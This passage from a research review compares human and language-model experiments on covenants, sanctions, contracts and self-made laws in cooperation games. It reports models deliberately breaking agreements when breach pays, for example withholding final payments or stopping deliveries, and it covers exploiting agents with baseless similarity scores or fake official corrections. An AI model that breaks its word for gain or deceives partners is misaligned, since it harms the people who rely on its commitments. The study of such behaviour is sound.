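The 90% in the last row of the table is the best human evidence for covenants with penalties, but it comes from very few groups. The experimenters recalled people who had already played the game with and without sanctions and let them hold what Ostrom calls a "constitutional convention". Each group could decide how many tokens everyone should put in, whether to have fines, and how large to make them. Four of the six groups adopted a covenant, with fines from 10 cents to a dollar, and broke it in 4% of decisions. The two groups that adopted none averaged 56% of the maximum and defected in 42% of their decisions.

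The covenant may not explain the whole difference between 93% and 56%, because the groups sorted themselves, and people who can agree on a covenant might have cooperated anyway. A fairer comparison counts all six groups that had the choice. Before fees and fines, their yield averaged about 81%, slightly below the 85% of groups that had one discussion and then had sanctions imposed on them. After fees and fines, the six groups averaged about 79%, assuming that the two without a covenant paid no fines, compared with 67% for the groups with imposed sanctions.

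Having the choice doesn't seem to have produced more cooperation than a discussion followed by imposed sanctions, but the groups that wrote their own rules lost only 3 points to fees and fines, compared with 18 for the groups that had talked but not chosen. Experience may explain part of this difference, since everyone at the conventions had played before and some had probably learned how much they could lose through fining.

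### What people did with the chance to talk

Telling people the best strategy does not seem to be a substitute for a covenant, which suggests that talk does more than help them work that strategy out. Ostrom cites a 1995 experiment in which Moir told participants in a shared-resource game which joint strategy would earn the group the most. Their behaviour changed in the next round and then went back to what it had been. Isaac, McCue and Plott had found much the same in a public goods game in 1985.

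The discussions also let people make promises and complain when somebody broke one. Groups that talked learned only the total number of tokens in the pool, so they didn't know who had cheated, but they scolded the unknown offender anyway. In Ostrom's account, a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often brought the offender back to the agreed level. She concludes that the participants had absorbed a norm of keeping promises long before the experiment. That norm seems to have held most people to their agreements even though nobody could trace a breach to them.

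Participants in most of these sessions could talk for free. Janssen, Tyson and Lee point out in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* that communication takes time and effort when people share real resources, and that typical experiments leave this out. In one condition in Ostrom's chapter, groups could hold a discussion only if members had voluntarily contributed a set sum, which is itself a small social dilemma. Charging for discussion reduced its benefit but left most of it intact. These groups averaged about 80% of the maximum, compared with 34% without talk.

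### Moving to a group that punishes

People may avoid a covenant with effective penalties at first but join it later. In an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach published in 2006, participants chose every round between a group with sanctions and a group without. Most avoided the sanctions at first, but over time they moved, until the group without sanctions was nearly empty. The participants never talked or promised anything, so the experiment tested only one part of a covenant, whether people will choose to live under sanctions.

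*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, by Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, describes the design in detail because the study repeated it exactly. Twelve people played 30 rounds of a public goods game with 20 tokens each. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally within each group. Everyone then received another 20 tokens. Members of the group with sanctions could spend these to change other people's earnings, and each token spent either added one token or removed three. Before choosing a group again, people saw the average earnings in both.

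If everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, each member earns 52 tokens a round, and if nobody contributes, each earns 40. By the last round of the original experiment, 93% of the 84 participants had chosen sanctions. They contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while the few who stayed outside contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. Without punishment, members would have earned about 51.6 from the same contributions, so punishment cost the average member only about 0.2 tokens in that round. Punishment cost members more in earlier rounds, before everyone had learned what to expect, and a comparison of last rounds omits that cost.

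Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment in seven European laboratories with 1,008 people. In five of them, sanctions did better on all three criteria that the researchers had set in advance: more people chose them, contributed more under them and earned more. In the other two, Oxford and Warsaw, earnings were only slightly higher under sanctions, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. In Warsaw, 83% of participants ended up in the group with sanctions and contributed 18 tokens each. That should have earned them about 50.8 tokens each, but they earned 45.8. Punishment was still destroying nearly half of the gain from cooperation in the thirtieth round. In Oxford it destroyed about 70% of a smaller gain, and only 64% of participants chose the sanctions.

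The same rules, translated as closely as possible and run with the same software, worked with almost no friction in one population but lost much of their benefit in another. Judged by contributions alone, Warsaw would have looked like a success.

Some punishment also lands on the wrong people. In the token game, Ostrom found a few fines that looked like "blind revenge". People who had been fined couldn't see who had done it, so they fined the members who had kept the covenant most faithfully by putting the fewest tokens into the pool, suspecting them of having imposed the fines.

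Open revenge may be worse, since peer punishment often fails to make groups better off when its targets can punish back. Kamei and Tabero (2025) start from this well-known result in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*. In their experiment, sanctions had modest effects whether individuals decided alone or teams of three discussed the decision first. Gürerk and colleagues' design made retaliation difficult because it listed members in a new random order each round, so nobody could follow a particular person over time. The agents in the processor pool would lack this protection if their log named the agent behind each sanction.

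### Which parts AI agents may lack

Repeated talk has the strongest support in these experiments, and agents can talk. But its effect on people depended on their feeling bound by promises and hurt by rebukes. Telling participants the right strategy without any promise had almost no lasting effect. An agent that treats "we agreed on 200 hours" as just more information might behave like Moir's participants, complying for a round and then gradually returning to its earlier behavior.

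Self-chosen rules seem mainly to have saved people the expense of fining. Ostrom notes that people also fined less when fining cost more, because the fees came out of their own pay. An agent that spends its owner's money may not hold back in the same way. The people who wrote the best covenants also remembered earlier sessions that had gone badly. An agent that starts each job with no memory of the last would bring no such experience to the convention unless its owner kept and supplied records.

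The experiments provide limited evidence about reputation because their designs removed most of it. Participants made decisions anonymously, and each session of the token game lasted 60 to 90 minutes, with the same eight people throughout. The evidence for reputation comes from field studies of communities that have maintained shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems for long periods. Ostrom observes that these communities tend to admit users who live permanently nearby and have a long-term stake in the resource, since such people are more likely to be trustworthy. Nobody assigned the communities their rules at random, so their survival is weaker evidence of cause than a laboratory comparison, but it is the only evidence here about agreements that last for years. An AI agent has no comparable permanence if its owner can rename or replace it.

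## Experiments in which language models negotiate and keep agreements

Language models, too, seem to cooperate better in lasting partnerships. In *CoopEval*, where a score of 1 means full cooperation, models scored 0.59 when they met the same partners repeatedly, but at most 0.32 when their partners changed every round. They scored 0.80 when they met only once but could sign a contract that the software carried out.

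### Four dilemmas and the arrangements added to them

Two of the four games in *CoopEval* are variants of games described earlier. In its prisoner's dilemma, both agents get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In its public goods game, three agents each decide whether to put one point into a pot, which grows by half before they split it equally.

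In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both name 5, each earns 5, but either could earn 6 by naming 4 instead. The same reasoning applies at each lower price until both name 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, and the partner decides whether to share the returns. They earn 10 each if the investor pays in and the partner shares, and 4 each if the investor doesn't pay in and the partner doesn't share. If the investor pays in and the partner keeps everything, the partner gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

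The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and left the games' names out of the prompts so that a model couldn't just recall the textbook answer. Without any further arrangement, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

The researchers then added one arrangement at a time:

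- **Repetition.** The same agents played again and again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and could see the last three rounds. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here, the threat of permanent retaliation works from 50% upwards.
- **Reputation.** Each agent met a randomly chosen partner every round and could see that partner's recent play. An extended version added the play of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners.
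- **Mediation.** An agent could let a mediator choose its move. A sensible mediator for two agents cooperates if both delegate and defects if only one does, so delegating is safe. Each agent proposed a mediator, and they voted on which one to use.
- **Contracting.** Each agent proposed a list of payments attached to the possible actions. The agents voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

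Suppose the contract for the prisoner's dilemma requires a defector to transfer 2 points to the other agent. If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3 − 2 = 1. If the partner defects, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 and defecting earns 1 − 2 + 2 = 1. Cooperating therefore earns more whatever the partner does. A signatory can still defect, but it can't avoid the penalty, because the software makes the transfer.

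Only contracting tests an agreement backed by an outside penalty, and repetition and reputation involve no agreement. In theory, each arrangement can sustain full cooperation among self-interested agents, but the measured scores differed widely. The table gives the overall scores from *CoopEval*, along with its average payoffs for each game converted to the same scale.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Overall |
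|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Reputation, extended | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracting | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracting did better than repetition overall because of its results in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. The two were close in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did better in the trust game. The gap was largest in the public goods game, the only one with three players. This is likely because an agent that stops contributing to punish a free-rider also hurts the third agent, whereas a contract can charge only the free-rider. The processor pool also has three members, so the public goods result is probably the better guide to it.

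A contract can raise the group's total and still leave a member worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each agent gets if everyone defects. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points each agent gets from full cooperation. Claude's average varied so much between runs that the exact figure is unreliable, but *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

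### When partners change

In theory, retaliation fails when an agent can escape its record. Cooperation was still much lower in the reputation games than in the repetition games, even though every agent's next partner could see its recent record and another round was just as likely.

The models used the records mostly to punish. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they didn't reward cooperation, and they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history yet. A group that behaves like this can easily fall into mutual defection and has no obvious way to return to cooperation. In the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except the Gemini models also defected at least half the time.

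The reasoning the models wrote before choosing is consistent with this. They sometimes cited reciprocity as a reason when their partners stayed the same, but not when their partners changed. With changing partners, 58% of the explanations mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions. *CoopEval* also suggests that when partners rotate, a few uncooperative agents may undermine cooperation for everyone.

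Extending the histories lowered the score from 0.321 to 0.227, possibly because the models handle long histories poorly. When the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 70% to 90%, the average payoff under simple reputation fell from 1.54 to 1.32, although in theory a higher chance should make cooperation easier. A public register of who kept the covenant may therefore do little for a group with changing membership, unless the members also have a rule for rewarding good records.

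### When only the best earners survive

Owners will presumably drop agents that earn too little. The study simulated this with a population that began with equal shares of the six models. Over 1,000 steps, models that earned more gained population share from those that earned less.

With no arrangement, this pressure reduced the cooperation score from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition the score rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation or contracting it rose to 1.00. The models that had handled the arrangements badly lost their share of the population. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes worked out that delegating to the mediator was its best option and then chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". (The researchers couldn't run this simulation for reputation, because its games don't yield a payoff for each pairing of models.)

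After selection, contracting had almost no advantage over repetition. If owners choose agents by their earnings and keep them in stable groups, contracts may add little. But the simulation selected among only six general-purpose models. An agent trained specifically to exploit cooperators might have spread, and *CoopEval* leaves that test to future work.

### Formal and informal contracts on a board

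Wyse and colleagues used a more complicated game, in which agents must work out for themselves what is worth agreeing on. Two copies of the same model cross a four-by-four grid of coloured squares, and each gives up a chip of the matching colour for every square it enters. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips. An agent scores only if it reaches the goal, earning 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left.

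Neither agent has chips of the other's colour, so they can offer to pay for each other's moves, but these offers are not binding. On average across six models, agents failed to make 32% of promised payments. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B. These figures include payments missed because an agent had run out of the right chips.

The researchers then let the agents negotiate a contract before moving. In the formal version, a separate model acting as judge converted the agreement into a list of who would pay for which square. Once both agents had accepted the list, the software moved the chips automatically, and an agent that couldn't pay scored zero. In the natural-language version, the judge reread the whole negotiation at every turn, instead of making a list, and decided whether the agreement covered the next move. If it did, the software again moved the chip. A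 third version let agents promise each other a share of the points for reaching the goal.

Formal contracts raised the agents' joint score from 77% of the maximum to 89%. The clearest differences appeared on boards where each agent needed two chips from the other. Both agents reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a formal contract and 46% with a natural-language one.

The natural-language contracts seem to have done worse than no contract because their vaguer terms gave agents the impression that everything was settled. Bad faith can't explain the result, because software enforced these contracts as well as the formal ones. Both kinds covered about 2.6 squares per game, when the two agents together needed four. Agents with a formal contract made up the difference by accepting an average of 1.4 further offers per game, but those with a natural-language contract accepted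 only 0.7. When agents with a natural-language contract turned down an offer, they reasoned 94% of the time that the contract made further trading unnecessary, compared with 74% under formal contracts. A covenant written in broad terms could do the same damage by discouraging the small favours that would have covered its gaps.

Contracts also did little for agents that didn't need them. On boards where only one of the two agents could reach the goal alone, formal contracts raised the dependent agent's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the independent agent's.

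Both agents could have gained from a contract. Suppose the stronger agent would finish with 70 points alone and the weaker with none. If the stronger agent pays for one red square in return for two blue ones, it ends with 75 points and the weaker agent with 65. But the stronger agent gains only if it reroutes across two blue squares, so it must plan its path and the contract together. Wyse and colleagues think the models may have failed at this and settled for even-handed terms. In 49% of the formal contracts on these boards, each agent paid for the same number of squares. An owner has no reason to let an agent sign a contract if the agent gains nothing from it.

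These results come from copies of one model playing a single game, usually once per board, so they don't show how a contract holds up between different models or over time.

### Supply contracts that nothing enforces

In the experiments above, software carried out whatever the agents had signed. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), the agents carry out the contract themselves. A customer and a caterer negotiate it in ordinary language, then perform it over 11 weeks that alternate between payment and production. The caterer faces changing prices, lost deliveries and spoiled ingredients, which the customer can't see. Either side can stop performing at any time without a fine, and they can't talk again after signing. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all newer than those in the other contract experiments.

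The researchers scored negotiation separately from performance. A language model first translated each signed contract into prices, deliveries, payments and fallback clauses. The researchers then calculated the probability that the parties could fulfil those terms, and what each side would earn on average if it kept the contract for as long as the other did. They compared those earnings with what each side would have had without a deal.

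The models signed contracts in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 15% of the contracts didn't benefit both sides, and about 23% had a chance of being fulfilled below the researchers' 95% standard. These problems were concentrated in the least predictable conditions. In one of the two most uncertain settings, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that on average benefited both sides.

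The models also did worse than a simple concession rule, in which each side starts with an ambitious target and gradually lowers it towards what it would have without a deal. Each side accepts any offer that meets its current target and otherwise returns the other side's last offer with small changes. It never knowingly accepts a deal worse than no deal. The models did accept such deals, and they often settled for less than an earlier workable offer would have given them. Between 11 and 31% of the time, models playing caterers made proposals they couldn't reliably fulfil.

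The models also rarely wrote clauses for what should happen if a delivery fell short. But prompting them to add such clauses hardly made the contracts more workable, so this weakness is at most part of the explanation. The comparison also somewhat favors the rule, because it uses the rule's best contracts across many settings but the average of three negotiations for each pair of models.

### Breach when breach pays

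To test whether the models would keep agreements, Sajja and colleagues gave them 180 ready-made contracts and a programmed partner that kept its side until the model broke its own. When playing the caterer, Claude broke the contract in 42% of games, GPT in 29% and Gemini in 16%. A program written to comply broke it in 3%, when bad luck made the terms impossible to meet.

As a customer, GPT broke the contract first in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. This is the last-round problem from the theory of repeated games, since a caterer with nothing left to deliver can't retaliate. GPT earned 366 on average this way, compared with 344 for the complying program. Some of the caterers' breaches were also planned. In one game, Claude delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then stopped.

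The models broke their contracts about as often when they had a 95% chance of being able to fulfil them as when they had a 55% chance, so difficulty doesn't explain the breaches. According to a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of caterers' breaches were deliberate.

However, the researchers had told the models to maximise their earnings and given them no reason to keep their word. When the researchers added an instruction not to breach first, or told the models that they would deal with each other again, breach rates fell to between 3% and 13%. Nothing outside the agents enforced the instruction, so it was a written constitution in the sense used here, and it worked fairly well.

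Compliance lowered earnings. With both additions in place, customers' earnings fell to roughly those of the complying program, as one would expect once they stopped keeping money they owed. Caterers earned substantially less than the program, so they were losing more than the money they would have gained by breaking agreements. An owner who cares only about this month's profit would have no reason to add either instruction.

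### Executed agreements and agreements left to good faith

An agreement that the environment carries out can succeed where one that relies on the agents' good faith fails. The best evidence within a single game comes from Wyse and colleagues, whose agents broke about a third of their voluntary promises to pay for each other's moves and did better when software made the payments. But the contract also let agents plan together before moving, which could explain some of the improvement. *CoopEval* and the catering experiment show a larger contrast, but they differ in their games, models and length. None of these experiments had agents sign the same contract and varied only whether software carried it out.

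Execution isn't always necessary for cooperation. In the trust game, repeated play produced a score of 0.89 with no agreement or penalty, because it gave selfish agents a reason to cooperate. In the catering contracts, one sentence in the prompt prevented most breaches by changing what the agent's owner had asked of it. Agents did not act in good faith when their only instruction was to earn as much as possible and the relationship was about to end.

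Software can also carry out only the parts of an agreement it can observe, such as the transfer of a chip or a payment. In the processor pool, the scheduler could take back two hours for every hour an agent used above 300, but it couldn't enforce the promise never to take more than one needs.

### The missing bill

None of these experiments charged agents for negotiating, monitoring or using tokens, the units of text that language model providers bill for. Payoffs in *CoopEval* consist only of points from the game. In the board game, chips are costly, but the eight turns of negotiation and the judge are free. Charging for tokens would have made the natural-language contracts especially expensive, because the judge had to reread the conversation every turn. Wyse and colleagues list the cost of forming contracts as a subject for later work. Sajja and colleagues count payments, the value of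 the food and the cost of ingredients, but not the cost of negotiations, which could last 50 rounds. Monitoring was free and accurate because the software reported every relevant move, payment or delivery.

In the prisoner's dilemma, contracting requires four responses from each agent (to propose, vote, sign and play), while playing without a contract requires one. Contracting raised the average payoff from 1.10 to 1.84, so it would still benefit agents on average if they were charged less than about 0.25 points for each of the three extra responses.

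Repetition already brings the average payoff to 1.77 per round. If agents that meet repeatedly negotiated a new contract each round, it could add only about 0.07 points a round, which would be a net gain only if each additional response reduced the payoff by less than 0.025 points. With a standing covenant, negotiated once and kept for the expected five rounds, that limit would be about five times higher. This comparison assumes that a contract would work as well in a long relationship as in a single meeting, but *CoopEval* never combined contracts with repetition.

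### Cooperation between similar agents, without an institution

Copies of one model review each other poorly because they share errors, but their similarity may make them better partners. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models cooperate, without promises or enforcement, when they learn how similar they are to the other player.

If two agents usually decide alike, each agent's choice is evidence about the other's. In the same prisoner's dilemma, if the other agent makes the same choice with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating earns 2b on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b is above one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Critics object that one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting still earns more whatever the other does.

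The researchers gave nine models a figure, from 0 to 100%, for their similarity to the other player. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

The effect was much weaker in the three-player public goods game. The simple theory predicts the same threshold of one half for that game, so it doesn't fully explain the models' behavior.

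The models also trusted the similarity score too readily, whatever its source. In a further test with five models, the researchers told them that the score came from one of ten sets of questions or tasks, two of which were random coin tosses and die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude treated the random scores as meaningful. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised them as noise, but still cooperated in roughly 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score was 100%. A dishonest agent could exploit this by presenting a baseless high score and then defecting.

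When similarity scores were based on the models' actual answers to questions about moral choices or personality, the models recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. When the scores came from a difficult academic test, the models recovered about 2%, because their answers agreed so seldom that they nearly always defected. When the models judged their own similarity, they recovered between 40% and 80%, and they tended to consider themselves more alike than their answers on the academic test suggested.

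Kundu and colleagues rank the moral and personality scores second among the arrangements in *CoopEval*, just above mediation. That ranking compares their results from the prisoner's dilemma with *CoopEval*'s averages over four games, three of which are mostly harder for the models. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the result with these scores is 72%, compared with 77% for repetition, 83% for mediation and 84% for contracting. Only the best version of the scores, at 80%, beats repetition. The two studies also used different models, so small gaps shouldn't count for much.

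The approach could still be cheap, because each agent would answer a set of questions once and could reuse the results with many partners instead of negotiating each time. But Kundu and colleagues didn't charge for the questions either, and they limited their tests to 150 per set because of the expense. For pairs of agents that run on similar models and can trust the score, the approach might achieve much of what a contract does.

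## Experiments in which AI agents share a resource and make their own rules

Overuse does more lasting damage to a lake than to the processor pool, because the fish that agents catch this month can't breed to restock the lake for the next. *Cooperate or Collapse* used a simulated lake to test whether groups of language models could preserve a shared resource by talking. Later studies added laws, votes, sanctions and leaders to similar games.

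### The simulated lake

GovSim is a version of the shared-resource game described earlier, in which five agents fish a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The software then shows everyone what each agent caught, and the agents discuss the results in ordinary language. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and the game ends. A group survives if it gets through 12 months.

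Slight overfishing can empty the lake in three months. If each agent takes 12 tons a month instead of the sustainable 10, the stock falls to 80 tons in the second month and 40 in the third. The agents then try to take 60 tons together and empty the lake.

The researchers tested 15 models on the lake and on two equivalent problems, a pasture and a polluted river, running each model five times per problem. The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, survived in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus survived in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6, while most of the others never survived. An independent replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced these results, including the advantage of larger models.

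Some of the failures seem to have come more from poor foresight than from greed. Groups survived significantly longer when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. In the human experiments, telling people the best joint strategy had almost no lasting effect. A rule may therefore help some language models in a way it doesn't help people, just by stating the consequences of overfishing.

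Newer models do better, but not reliably. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models from four developers on a harsher version of the lake, where an agent starves if its catch and savings total less than 7 tons in a round. Even when agents could not make laws, at least one survived 12 rounds in 29 of 40 runs. All five GPT-5.4 Mini agents survived in every run, while Claude Haiku 4.5 agents always emptied the lake, after an average of 2.6 rounds.

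Mistral Large 3 failed in the opposite way. Its groups never overfished, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived, even though the lake could have fed them all. Judged only by overfishing, these groups would appear to cooperate perfectly. Their restraint resembles the needless refusals that one of the rival hypotheses predicts, although no covenant caused it here.

### Laws written as programs

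Rehm then let the same models govern themselves. After each harvest and discussion, every agent could propose a law written as a short program. A law could limit catches, set penalties for exceeding the limits, move fish between agents' savings and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group.

The software first ran each proposed law on a copy of the lake. It rejected programs that crashed or broke the rules of the game, for example by creating fish from nothing, and gave the agent that wrote them two chances to fix them. The other agents then saw a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, and voted. A law that won a majority ran automatically every round until the agents repealed or amended it.

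This arrangement is closer to a covenant with penalties than the contracts in the previous section are, because the members write their own standing rules and the software enforces them. But unlike a covenant, a law also binds the agents that voted against it, even though they never accepted the obligation.

A law written as code has a definite effect, but that effect may not be what its author intended. Mistral Small 4 passed a law to top up the savings of poor agents from the treasury, but the code didn't deduct the payments from the treasury. The test missed the error because no agent was poor at the time. Whenever an agent later qualified for a payment, the software detected that fish had been created from nothing and cancelled the payment. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a law as a "fair lottery" for deciding who had to leave, but the code chose by length of membership.

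### Survival and yield

Rehm compared groups with and without self-government on three lakes. A group of five agents needs 35 tons a round. The first lake can supply 50 tons a round indefinitely. The second shrinks until it supplies 32.5, so all five can survive only if they save during the early rounds. The third shrinks until it supplies 28, enough for four. In the table, the catch is a percentage of the most that a full-sized lake could supply over 12 rounds.

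| Lake | Nobody starved, without laws | Nobody starved, with laws | Catch, without laws | Catch, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | 21 of 40 runs | 30 of 40 runs | 67% | 76% |
| Just sufficient | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 44% | 50% |
| Too small | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 42% | 45% |

Self-government improved survival on the ample lake, but the evidence is only suggestive. The improvement is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035) but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21).

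Nearly half of the net gain came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which went from no successful runs to four out of five and more than tripled its average catch. The largest gain therefore went to a model that had failed completely without the institution, which counts against the idea that institutions help only agents that already cooperate. GPT-5.4 Mini survived every run and had the same catch with or without laws, so for that model, on that lake, law-making only added overhead.

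Results for the other models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two Qwen models each rose from three successes to five. Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one, and Mistral Large 3 still had none. GPT-5.4 Nano rose from four to five without enacting any laws, so its improvement must be due to chance or a side effect of drafting and discussing proposals.

### When the lake can't feed everyone

When the lakes shrank, a larger share of the agents' valid proposals could remove a member: 14% on the ample lake, 29% on the second and 23% on the third. But the agents almost never passed these proposals. On the third lake, they voted on 118 proposals that named somebody for removal in their list of effects, and passed two.

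Many of these proposals were more drastic than necessary. The third lake could feed four of the five agents, yet 91 of the 118 proposals would have removed at least two members at once. Only one of those 91 passed. It removed four agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. That run was the only one of the 40 in which nobody starved, but Rehm doesn't count removal as starvation, so most people would probably not call it a success for the community.

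The agents could also repeal and amend laws, but Rehm doesn't report how often they did. The experiment therefore shows that agents changed what they proposed under stress, but not how well they revised existing laws.

Support for removing someone depended heavily on how the ballot presented the removal. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and collected 2,382 usable votes from models on different versions of it. When the law would remove someone immediately and the ballot named them, 8% voted for it. When the law would remove someone only if the stock later fell below a threshold, 55% did. Two-thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, which suggests that most understood what they were voting on. Agents may therefore find it easier to agree in advance on how to share a shortage than to choose who loses once it begins.

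The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves also depended on wording. When there were too few fish for five agents, they voted for their own removal 34% of the time. A note urging them to put their own survival first cut this to 2.5%, and a note about duty to the community raised it to 91%. The second note also endorsed removals and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so an appeal to duty alone would probably have had a smaller effect. Still, votes that change this much in response to a short note are weak evidence of a settled commitment.

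False information can have a similar effect. In an exploratory test on Qwen 3.5 Flash, a fake official correction raised support for removing an agent from 3 of 40 votes to 37 of 40. The correction falsely claimed that fish were scarce and that the agent had consented. Settling rules by vote therefore makes the voters' source of information a new point of failure.

Two changes each raised survival on the third lake from 1 run in 40 to 11 in 40. The first was to start the treasury with 100 tons, more than enough to cover the lake's shortfall. Ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members, but the agents had to pass laws to share out the fish, and only three of the eight models ever survived this way. The second change was to let the models reason at length before proposing and voting. All 11 successful groups in this condition removed members, and the groups that reached the twelfth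 round had an average of only about two agents left.

### What law-making costs

On the ample lake, the agents voted on 852 valid proposals and enacted 226, just over a quarter. That is about two proposals a round and one new law every two rounds. Each proposal needed an author, a summary and votes, and some had to be repaired first. Rehm doesn't report how much computing this used, and the experiment didn't deduct it from the agents' fish, so the rise in catch from 67% to 76% doesn't account for it.

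Discussion can take more model calls than voting. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) replaced conversation with proposals and votes because talking required too many calls. Each agent proposes a rule and then votes, which takes two calls per agent per round, or 16 calls for eight agents. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GovSim in which eight agents could exchange up to 50 messages in a single discussion. If proposing and voting works as well as discussion, many of the calls used to make a covenant may be unnecessary.

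### Rules by vote, and copying the successful

Gupta and colleagues gave their agents no explicit formula linking actions to rewards, so the agents had to learn the consequences of fishing from experience. In each round, an agent chooses how hard to fish, consumes a fixed amount and starves if its savings run out. It can see how some of the others are doing, and it may give up some of its own resources to punish another agent. The group then votes to adopt a norm stated in ordinary language. The norm is enforced only if members choose to punish, so it is close to a covenant that relies on its members, though voting for a norm is not the same as promising to follow it.

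To separate the effects of voting and imitation, the researchers ran four versions of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, ten times for each combination of model, lake and starting attitude. Groups with neither a shared norm nor information about how others were doing survived an average of 16.2 rounds. Those that could only learn from others did little better, at 17.6, while those that could only vote on a norm survived 27.1. Groups with both averaged about 23 rounds, a figure derived from the overall average across the four versions.

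Imitation probably hurt because the agents that catch the most fish in a month may be the ones emptying the lake. If the three agents in the processor pool could see which of them finished its work fastest, the other two might likewise copy the one that grabbed the most hours.

The benefit of voting depended heavily on the model. With a voted norm and no imitation, GPT-4o groups survived 16.7 rounds on average, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3. In the full simulation, groups of smaller models on a slow-growing lake collapsed early whether or not they started with altruistic beliefs. On a fast-growing lake, some groups that started with altruistic beliefs fished too little and starved, as Mistral Large 3's agents did in Rehm's experiment.

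The study provides less evidence about punishment. When Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off partway through a simulation, cooperation declined faster, but the agents were simple programs following fixed rules. The researchers did not run this test with language models.

The effect of reputation is also hard to isolate in these games. GovSim publishes every agent's catch in every run, so there are no runs without a public record to compare against. Most of the 2024 models emptied the lake despite that record.

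### Sanctions that members may avoid

In Rehm's experiment, software enforced the laws, but people often have to punish one another at their own expense. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would punish on those terms, using the design of Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Seven agents played 15 rounds, choosing in each round whether to join the group with sanctions. The agents couldn't talk, so the experiment tested sanctions without a covenant.

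Llama 3.3 70B behaved much like the people in the original experiment, choosing sanctions in nearly every round and contributing an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o also nearly always chose sanctions, but contributed only about 14. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, chose sanctions 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. It gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, sometimes explaining that free-riding would maximise its payoff. A larger reasoning model, o1-preview, gave that little in 51% of its decisions, but it had only one run, while most models had five.

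The sanctions thus failed to attract the agents that most needed restraining, as theory predicts when joining is voluntary. The experiment can't show how much the sanctions helped the agents that did join, because it had no condition in which sanctions were unavailable.

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while the people in the original experiment did the reverse. Rewards only move tokens within the group, whereas each punishment destroys four tokens.

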